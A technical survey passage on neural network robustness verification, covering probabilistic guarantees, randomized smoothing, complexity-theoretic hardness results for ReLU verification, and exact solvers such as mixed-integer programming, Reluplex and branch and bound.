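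The minimum safety level among the samples can't be below r*, since every sample is a permitted input. By the argument above, it exceeds r̄(η) with probability at most (1 − η)^N. In the example with τ = 0.78, half of all runs of 1,375 tests would find a minimum below about −0.01, which shows that the network is unsafe. About 8% of runs would find no unsafe input. In those runs, the tester would correctly report a failure probability of at most 1%, even though the network is not robust.

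Anderson and Sojoudi combine sampling with bisection to find the largest ball on which a random input is misclassified with probability at most η. Each radius requires new samples. Every step has a small chance of a false result, so a careful tester divides δ among the steps. This adds few samples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. However, that number grows in proportion to 1/η. Lowering the failure probability from 1% to one in a million takes nearly 14 million passing tests, and no number of tests can bring it to zero.

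### The case for a probabilistic guarantee

Weng and colleagues list other kinds of noise that, like sensor noise, nobody chooses: rounding in digital storage, preprocessing of the input and background noise in the environment. For such noise, the worst case poorly describes what will happen.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognizes objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and it will probably be too large to verify even if it has none. A verifier returns "unsafe" whether a network fails on one input in ten or one in a trillion, but the difference matters to the manufacturer, who still has to decide whether to deploy the network.

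Webb and colleagues also made rare failures much easier to measure. Their method draws random inputs, keeps the tenth with the worst safety levels, copies these to restore the sample size, and moves each copy at random among inputs at least as bad as the current cutoff. It repeats this until the cutoff reaches the unsafe region. Each round contributes a factor of about one tenth, and the product of the factors estimates the failure probability. They tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, 172 of which were known to have counterexamples. Ordinary random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no counterexamples for eight of these 172. The new method found counterexamples for all of them, typically in about 3 seconds per run instead of 3 minutes.

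A probabilistic guarantee can also cover a much larger ball. *PROVEN* reuses a worst-case verifier's linear lower bound on the safety level and calculates how often it is positive under the noise. For a tolerated failure probability of 0.01%, Weng and colleagues report radii up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case ones on small networks and up to 32.8% larger on big ones. These probability bounds are certain to hold if the noise model is right, but they are loose because the worst-case bound is loose. By sampling the network directly, Anderson and Sojoudi certified radii up to nearly 50 times larger than *PROVEN* did at the same failure probability, but with a one in 100,000 chance that a guarantee is false.

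Another complaint about worst-case requirements is that they reduce accuracy. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) analyse a simple case in which each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. The extra error required for robustness shrinks like 1/√d if the classifier may fail on any fixed, nonzero share of the perturbations, but doesn't shrink if it may fail on none. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist most perturbations. It classified 93.82% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.38% for an adversarially trained network. On 88.55% of the test images, it was right for at least 99% of the random perturbations tried.

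Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, question whether such special training is needed. They compared 229 networks and concluded that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise as a by-product, usually by more than training aimed at noise does. These are some of their figures for one type of network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Correct without noise | Of these, correct under uniform noise of radius 0.03 | Correct under AutoAttack |
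|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Adversarial training looks better in the middle column because that column excludes images the network misclassifies even without noise. Over all test images, the network trained with random noise stays correct on about 93% under noise, and the adversarially trained network on about 84%. If random noise this small is the only concern, adversarial training is therefore the worse choice. At a radius of 0.12 the order reverses, with about 66% for the noise-trained network and 80% for the adversarially trained one.

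### When someone chooses the input

None of this protects against an adversary, who doesn't draw inputs from the noise distribution. In the example network, unsafe inputs make up only 0.18% of the cube, but gradient descent leads directly to one. The last column of the table shows the same problem on real images. An ordinary network that is right 97.64% of the time under random noise correctly classifies fewer than one test image in a thousand under AutoAttack. Robey and colleagues' network, which passed the 99% criterion on 88.55% of images, had 0.71% accuracy under PGD.

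Lowering η doesn't close the gap between r̄(η) and r*. For the linear classifier of the previous section, the failure probability was below 10⁻¹⁶⁷, yet an adversary could still succeed in one step. The probabilistic level bounds r* from above, as an attack does, so a positive r̄(η) at any fixed η > 0 doesn't show that r* is nonnegative.

Even an attacker who can only guess benefits from repeated attempts. With a failure probability of 0.18%, the attacker has better than even odds of succeeding within 376 attempts, and with a probability of 1%, within 69.

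Webb and colleagues acknowledge that where there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that the counterexamples may even have probability zero under the noise. For example, a finite number of isolated unsafe points does not change r̄(η) for any positive η.

### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also be part of the defence. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a "smoothed" classifier from any trained classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier repeatedly runs the base classifier on copies of the image, each with fresh, independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. It returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give such a copy.

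The smoothed classifier has a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the base classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two classes, we can set p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

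The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible base classifier:

1. An adversary shifts the image by a distance L, and the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. All we know about the base classifier is that the region it gives the top label holds a share p_A of the original cloud.
2. The shift does the most damage if that region lies where the shifted cloud is thinnest compared with the original one. That ratio depends only on the position along the direction of the shift, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
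3. The shifted cloud has a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ) inside this region, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share is above one half exactly when L < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The argument uses only p_A from the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size and design. It is also tight, because for any larger shift, some base classifier with the same p_A has a smoothed version that changes its label.

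The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. *Position* (2025) likewise describes the model as recast into a smoothed classifier, which is then certified. If a base classifier labels one isolated point near a dog picture "cat", it is not robust there. The noise lands on that point with probability zero, so smoothing removes the flaw and the smoothed classifier's certificate is correct. The base classifier still has no guarantee when it is run without the noise.

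The radius certified for a smoothed classifier can also be smaller than the one an exact verifier would certify for the original network. We can treat the example network with τ = 0.78 as a classifier with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and smooth it at (0, 0, 0) with σ = 0.1. About 1.6% of the noisy copies are labeled unsafe, so p_A is 0.984 and smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius of about 0.21. The nearest inputs that the original network labels unsafe are about 0.28 away, at points such as (0.195, 0, −0.195), so an exact verifier would certify a radius of about 0.28 for that network.

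For a real network, no one can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability 99.9%, and insert that bound into the formula. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, which allows about ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images.

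*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this rules smoothing out for security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee, and that lowering the risk takes many more noisy copies. The increase looks modest, though. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted chance of error, so reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies for the same bound. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to δ. Large radii are harder to certify by sampling. A thousand copies that all agree certify a radius of 2.46σ, and a hundred thousand certify only 3.81σ.

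Running the smoothed classifier involves a second approximation, because a deployed system can average over only finitely many noisy copies of the input. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the system abstains if the vote is too close, and it returns a label different from the ideal classifier's with probability at most 0.1%. The certificate guarantees only that the ideal classifier's label stays the same within the certified radius. An adversary who stays just inside that radius can still push the vote towards a tie and make the deployed system abstain often.

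Smoothing is attractive because it scales. Cohen and colleagues used it to reach 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder for the base classifier to classify. Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. At σ = 1, its certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

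Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level vary from image to image to reduce this trade-off. The formula for R assumes σ is constant throughout the certified ball, so they choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and each certificate gets half the permitted error. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by 15.6% to 20% relative to earlier methods with varying noise, using about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

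Other recent work tries to reduce the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) surveys methods that stop sampling once the estimate is stable, use fewer noisy copies for easy images, or reuse results from related classifiers, and notes that all of them still run the network on noisy copies at test time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead passes the noise through a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster.

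Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, compare how much computation certification methods need on ImageNet at a small ℓ2 radius, 0.14. Smoothing with 2,000 runs of the network per image correctly labels and certifies 56.08% of images. A verification method that needs a single run certifies 35.0%, on a different architecture. They propose replacing the smoothing certificate with a quick check, tuned on a sample of typical images. The check takes one run, or 51 including the runs that determine the label. It approves 56.11% of images, compared with the 70.06% that full smoothing certifies regardless of whether the label is right.

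The check takes less computation because its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of future images will pass the check even though an adversary has changed their label. This holds for every perturbation within the radius, but only if the original images resemble the sample used for tuning. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can also choose which image to alter.

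## Why the exact level is intractable to compute

A worst-case guarantee for the trained network, rather than for a smoothed version of it, requires r* or at least a lower bound on it. The exact value, r*, is the minimum of a function that can have an enormous number of local minima.

### Bends and local minima

Two ReLUs are enough to make an output set nonconvex. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and the outputs y₁ = max(0, x) and y₂ = max(0, −x). As x rises from −1 to 1, the output moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0). The point halfway between the two ends, (0.5, 0.5), is not an output. Let the safety level be 1 − y₁ − 1.5y₂. At x = 1 the level is 0, which counts as safe, and every nearby input has a higher level. At x = −1 it is −0.5, which is unsafe. A search that moves downhill from a positive x ends at the local minimum at x = 1 and misses the unsafe input.

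The gap in the middle of the output set does not itself make the minimum hard to compute, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Here the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and minimizing over it gives the correct answer, −0.5. The hull of a large network's output set is hard to find, because anyone with a compact description of it could compute r* for every choice of safety level.

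Gradient descent solved the three-input example of the previous section from almost any starting point. One more input is enough to defeat it. Let

h(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|,

with each input within 0.2 of 0, and call the output safe if it is at most 1. If the search starts where x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₄, the first three gaps add up to the fourth, so h equals 2(x₁ − x₄). The search raises x₁ to 0.2, lowers x₄ to −0.2, leaves the other two inputs alone and stops at an output of 0.8. No nearby input does worse, and the safety level is a comfortable 0.2. But the input (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) has an output of 1.6, so r* is −0.6. The search gets stuck in this way whenever the two largest starting values share one of the four terms, which happens for 16 of the 24 possible orderings.

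Restarting the search a few times is enough for this small case, but not for a network that adds the outputs of fifty copies of h, each with its own inputs. That network has 200 inputs and 400 ReLUs, and a random start leads to its worst input with probability 3⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴. It is still easy to solve, because the copies don't interact and can be solved one at a time. The failure of local search therefore doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a proof has to rule out every such shortcut.

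### Counting the linear pieces

We can always find r* by splitting the ball into regions where no ReLU crosses its bend. The network is linear on each region, so a linear program can find the minimum safety level there, and r* is the lowest of these minima. In the three-input example, the regions are the six orderings of the inputs. Where x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, the output is 2(x₁ − x₃), and its maximum over the ball is 4ε. The other five regions give the same maximum.

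The number of regions is the obstacle. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider networks with d inputs, at most n neurons in each hidden layer, and ℓ layers, of which the last is the output layer. Each ReLU in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and n flat boundaries in d dimensions create at most about n^d regions. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer's ReLUs again have flat boundaries and cut the region into at most about n^d pieces. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers, the bound is therefore

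n^((ℓ−1)d),

up to a constant factor.

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most 1,276 regions, which a laptop can check quickly. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, which raises the upper bound to 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, though a particular network can have far fewer regions.

### The largest cut in a graph

The shortest proof that no method can avoid this difficulty unless P = NP uses graphs. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of at least k edges is known to be NP-hard.

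*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes how to turn a graph into a network. Each vertex becomes an input, and the output g(x) is the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, with two ReLUs per edge. Every input lies between −ε and ε, and the safety level is τ − g(x), as in the three-input example.

1. Hold every input fixed except one. As a function of that input, g is a constant plus a sum of V-shaped terms, so it is convex, and a convex function on an interval has its maximum at one of the ends. The input can therefore move to −ε or ε without lowering g.
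2. Do this for each input in turn. The result is a corner of the box with an output at least as large as that of the starting point, so some corner attains the maximum.
3. A corner divides the vertices into those at −ε and those at ε. Each edge between the two groups contributes 2ε to the output, and every other edge contributes 0. The output at a corner is therefore 2ε times the size of a cut, and every cut corresponds to a corner.

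It follows that

r* = τ − 2ε · (size of the largest cut).

Suppose a fast algorithm could decide whether r* is nonnegative. To find out whether a graph has a cut of at least k edges, we could build its network, set τ = 2ε(k − ½) and run the algorithm. r* is at most −ε if such a cut exists and at least ε otherwise. Building the network takes little time, so we could solve the cut problem quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. Even finding the sign of r* is therefore NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

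The three-input example is the network of a triangle. Any division of three vertices into two groups leaves two together, so the largest cut has 2 edges and r* = τ − 4ε, as before. The function h is the network of a square. Putting opposite corners in the same group cuts all four edges, while the input that trapped gradient descent corresponds to a cut of only two.

The same construction applies to ordinary classifier robustness. Suppose a classifier gives the label "safe" the constant score τ and the label "unsafe" the score g(x). It labels the input 0 "safe", since g(0) = 0, and it is robust there at radius ε exactly when the graph has no cut of k edges. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) extends hardness from ℓ∞ balls to other balls, including ℓ2 balls, by adding layers in front of the network that map every point of one ball into another.

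Unlike a large cut, which is evidence for a "yes" answer to the cut problem, an unsafe input is evidence for a "no" answer to the robustness problem. Problems whose "no" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time form the class coNP. Wurm shows that robustness in an ℓ∞ ball is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem there. If every robust network had a proof of robustness that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. So some robust networks probably have no such proof.

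### Logical formulas as networks

Katz and colleagues included an earlier hardness proof in *Reluplex*, starting from 3-SAT. Each logical variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A condition of the form "a or b or c" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up these values, so its output equals the number of conditions exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

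This works as long as every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. If every input is ½, then a, b and c are all ½ in every condition and add up to 1.5, so every condition counts as satisfied, even in a formula that has no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and a small ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this holds for every x between 0 and 1, so it excludes nothing. They replace it with |x − ½| − ½ = 0, which uses a V-shaped function, as in the cut network, to allow only 0 and 1. This repair makes the proof correct.

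Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the argument, which places the search for an unsafe input in NP. Katz and colleagues had argued that a computer can check a proposed input by running the network on it, but this would take too long if every unsafe input had an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead start from a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given this list, the rest of the problem is a linear program. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length, so if an unsafe input exists, a reasonably short one does too. The argument also shows that for any fixed number k of ReLUs, the problem takes polynomial time, however many inputs and linear units the network has, because there are at most 2^k lists to check.

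Simplifying the network in other ways does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that finding an input with a specified output is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their proof turns a formula with v variables and m conditions into a network with only 2v + m ReLUs. The network adds up |x − ½| over the inputs and subtracts a penalty for each violated condition, so its output reaches v/2 only at a satisfying assignment. In deeper networks, the problem stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is unlikely to be easy for any useful class of networks.

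### Approximate answers

An approximate value might be enough for verification. In a cut network, a random corner cuts each edge with probability ½, so the expected output there is at least half the maximum. Semidefinite programs give better approximations.

Approximating the maximum to within a constant factor is of little use for certification, which requires knowing whether the output g(x) crosses a threshold τ. Adding a second hidden layer that computes max(0, g(x) − τ) gives a network whose maximum is positive if an unsafe input exists and zero otherwise. An algorithm that found this maximum to within a factor of two, or even a million, would have to tell zero from a positive number, so it would solve the original problem. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any factor is also NP-hard with a single hidden layer.

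Approximating the largest safe radius is also hard, at least in the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all inputs. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that its certified radius falls below the true one by a factor smaller than about ln n for every network with n neurons, when n is large. They prove this by a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible, which is equally hard to approximate.

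Trained networks can be much easier to certify than this. On small ones, a fast method from the same paper certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values.

### Networks with few inputs

The graph networks need one input per vertex, so networks with few inputs may be easier. If both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, checking every region takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both numbers. With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, two inputs allow about 500,000 regions and ten inputs allow about 10²³.

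A better algorithm would keep the number of inputs, d, out of the exponent of n. Its running time might be 2^d · n³, for example, which is manageable for ten inputs and a thousand neurons. Theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard with respect to d, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class W[1], which most theorists believe is impossible.

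The proof starts from a graph in which each vertex has one of k colours. The task is to find a clique, a group of vertices that are all joined to each other, with one vertex of each colour.

1. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the value of each input selects a vertex of that colour. To make this work, they number the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8.
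2. Each input earns a point if it equals the number of a vertex of its colour. The network computes this with a narrow spike made of three ReLUs.
3. Each pair of inputs earns a point if its sum equals the sum for an edge between those two colours. This takes another three ReLUs per edge.

Suppose vertices 1 and 2 have the first colour, 4 and 8 have the second, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The input (2, 4) then scores three points, one for each vertex and one because 2 + 4 matches the edge. The input (1, 8) scores only two. In general, the highest possible score is k + k(k − 1)/2, and the network reaches it only if the graph contains the clique. Otherwise, the maximum is at least one point lower. The spikes have sloping sides, so inputs near a vertex number score part of a point, but never enough to reach the highest possible score without the clique.

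Froese and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Under this hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so checking every region is essentially the best possible method. Weng and colleagues' running-time bound for approximating the safe radius depends on the same hypothesis. The W[1]-hardness proof doesn't use the hypothesis, but the hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm.

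Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input when the number of layers is unlimited.

### Networks four neurons wide

A deep network with one input and one neuron per layer is easy to verify. Its output either never decreases or never increases as the input grows, so checking the two ends of the input interval is enough. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete with four neurons per layer, even for a single input between 0 and 1. Whether it is also hard for widths two and three is an open question.

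The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but now a single number encodes the values of all the variables. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4 with one digit per variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the input 7/16 is 0.13 in base 4, which means "true, false". The network reads the first digit, multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit, which brings the next digit to the front. It can read digits reliably because the encoding never uses 0 or 2. Numbers that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½ and those that begin with 3 lie above ¾, so a continuous function can change from one answer to the other in the gap between them. The network checks the conditions one after another, so it needs many layers but few neurons in each.

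It must also reject inputs that don't encode an assignment, such as 0.3. Bournez and colleagues use a function that maps x to 4x − 1 if its first base-4 digit is 1, to 4x − 3 if that digit is 3, and to 1 otherwise. Applying it twice takes 7/16 to ¾ and then to 0, but takes 0.3 to 0.2 and then to 1. For v variables, applying the function v times gives 0 only at the 2^v valid inputs, which form a fractal pattern. The function jumps at ¼ and ¾, but ReLU networks are continuous, so the actual network uses steep ramps instead. Much of the proof deals with inputs that fall on a ramp.

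*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers networks of width four that run repeatedly on their own output. For a limited number of runs, approximating the worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard. With no limit on the number of runs, no algorithm can compute such an approximation. The paper also extends hardness to width-six networks that use common smooth alternatives to the ReLU.

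The width-four proof relies on extremely precise inputs. Each variable takes up two binary digits, so a formula with 100 variables needs a 200-digit binary input. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 26 variables, and a computer can try all 67 million of their possible assignments. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every narrow network in exact arithmetic, but it implies little about narrow networks on ordinary hardware.

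### Random noise on the weights

Hard networks might also depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which a little noise would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on specially constructed examples, but Spielman and Teng explained its good performance in practice by showing that it is fast on average once small random noise is added to the numbers.

Soltanalian shows that verification has no such general guarantee. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). Soltanalian proves that, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no exact verifier has polynomial running time, averaged over the noise, for every network the adversary might choose. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error,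 and few theorists expect it to contain NP.

The exact cut reduction is too sensitive to noise for this purpose. A single edge can decide whether r* is ε or −ε, and noise on thousands of weights can easily outweigh one edge's effect. Soltanalian instead uses a theorem by Håstad. For 3-SAT formulas with m conditions, it is NP-hard even to distinguish those that some assignment satisfies completely from those in which every assignment violates at least m/10 of the conditions.

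Soltanalian turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per condition. The network's maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of conditions that an assignment can violate. The maxima for the two kinds of formula therefore differ by at least m/30, and a threshold halfway between them has a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. By Soltanalian's bound, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. Both the margin and this bound are proportional to m, so the margin is larger at every size. The chance that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.03% for 64 conditions, the smallest number in the proof. Anyone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly by building this network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

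### How far the theorems reach

Almost all of these results assume that P ≠ NP, or something stronger. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. He also notes that the answer might matter less in practice than it seems, because a polynomial-time algorithm could be too slow to use even if P = NP, and solvers could still work well on the problems people care about if P ≠ NP.

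That second possibility matters for verification because the theorems concern the hardest possible networks. Soltanalian says that the noise theorem does not show that trained networks are usually hard. Networks aren't trained to encode graphs or formulas, and the inputs of interest often lie in a small ball.

In a small ball, the inputs to many ReLUs may never change sign. A ReLU whose input can be both negative and positive within the ball is called an unstable neuron. Only unstable neurons need a choice between on and off, so a network with k of them requires at most 2^k linear programs. In the three-input example, all six ReLUs are unstable in a ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0, 0), but none are in a ball of the same radius around (0.5, 0, −0.5). Throughout that second ball, x₁ > x₂ > x₃, so the output is 2(x₁ − x₃) and its maximum is 2 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 2.8.

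Verifying a trained network can take far less computation than the worst case, even over larger regions. When Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks, considering both states of about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. They proved one safety property for 41 networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, although each network has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable on-off patterns.

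## Exact methods and their running times

An exact solver can find the sign of r* by checking every region on which the network is linear, but k unstable neurons can create up to 2^k such regions. Practical solvers reduce the work by computing bounds that can often rule out many regions at once.

### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

In 2019, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published a way to formulate verification as a mixed-integer program, a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers.

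Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose that z always lies between l and u on the ball. If l is at least 0, then y = z. If u is at most 0, then y = 0. Both are linear equations. Otherwise the neuron is unstable. It gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 rules out negative z. With a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z rules out positive z. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and minimizing the safety level subject to all of them gives r*. If only the sign of r* is needed, the solver can stop as soon as it has proved r* ≥ 0 or found an unsafe input.

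In the three-input example with ε = 0.2, every difference xᵢ − xⱼ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so each of the six ReLUs needs a binary variable. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is a surrogate bound, because allowing fractional values can only add possible outputs. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the solver picks one variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with both.

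The limits l and u must be valid, but they should also be tight, because looser limits let the fractional program overestimate a ReLU's output by more. If x₁ − x₂ is 0.1, its ReLU should output 0.1. With limits of ±0.4, the fractional program allows an output of up to 0.25, and with limits of ±4 it allows up to 2.05. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's annual competition every year since 2021, uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it first computes tight limits with its own linear bounds.

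### Repairing a false counterexample

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the ACAS Xu networks, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver combines a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for some branch of mathematics, which in Reluplex is linear arithmetic. Reluplex searches for an unsafe input, treating the input z and output y of each ReLU as separate variables.

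1. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including the condition that the network's output is unsafe. It ignores the ReLUs.
2. If every pair also satisfies y = max(0, z), the values describe a real unsafe input, and the solver stops.
3. Otherwise it picks a ReLU whose values don't match, changes z or y to repair it, and adjusts other variables to restore the linear equations.
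4. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
5. A case with no solution to its linear constraints is safe. If all cases are safe, the property holds.

For the example network with τ = 1, the first step might return the input (0, 0, 0) with all six ReLU outputs set to 0.2. The total of 1.2 is unsafe, but every ReLU receives 0 and so should output 0. Raising x₁ − x₂ to 0.2 repairs one ReLU, but the ReLU for x₂ − x₁ then receives −0.2 and still has to output 0. No unsafe input exists, so the solver can't finish by repairs alone and eventually has to split.

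Later solvers search differently. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two of them. Marabou 2.0 adds up the amounts by which the ReLUs are wrong and tries to reduce the total by continuous optimization. If the total reaches zero, it has found a real counterexample. NeuralSAT records impossible combinations of neuron states and skips every later case that contains one. In the example, x₁ > x₂, x₂ > x₃ and x₃ > x₁ can't all be true. This combination comes up only once there, but in a larger network it might recur in thousands of cases.

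### Branch and bound on the example network

The most successful tools now use branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs), according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Such a tool computes a lower bound on the safety level over the whole ball. If the bound is negative, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts it proves safe and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds an unsafe input.

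In the example network with ε = 0.2 and τ = 1, the output g(x) is safe if it is at most 1. Each of the three terms |xᵢ − xⱼ| is at most 0.4, so the bound on g is 1.2 and the surrogate bound on the safety level is −0.2, which is inconclusive. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ fixes two ReLUs at once, because one receives the difference and the other its negative. However, the split doesn't improve the bound, because x₁ − x₂ can still be 0.4.

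| Signs fixed so far | Bound on g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 | Split |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ − x₂) + 0.8 ≤ 1.2 | Split |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃ | (x₁ − x₃) + 0.4 ≤ 0.8 | Safe |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₃ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂) + 0.4 ≤ 1.2 | Split |
| x₁ ≥ x₃ ≥ x₂ | 2(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.8 | Safe |
| x₃ ≥ x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2(x₃ − x₂) ≤ 0.8 | Safe |

The half with x₂ ≥ x₁ is the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged, and it adds five nodes. The search therefore ends after 11 nodes, six of which are leaves, one for each ordering of the inputs. Every leaf has a bound of 0.8, and the input (0.2, 0, −0.2) attains this bound, so r* is exactly 0.2.

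The amount of work depends on how close the network is to being unsafe. For radius ε, the first bound is 6ε and the true maximum is 4ε. With τ = 1, the first bound alone proves safety up to a radius of 1/6. Between 1/6 and 1/4, the solver needs all 11 nodes. Beyond 1/4, the network is unsafe and an attack can end the search at once.

Gaps between the bound and the true maximum add up across a network. A network that sums fifty copies of g, each with its own three inputs, has a true maximum of 40 and a first bound of 60. To prove that the output never exceeds 50, the solver has to resolve 25 copies in every branch, because resolving each one lowers the bound by only 0.4. Splitting one copy after another produces 6²⁵ leaves, or about 3 × 10¹⁹. At a million leaves per second, this would take about 900,000 years.

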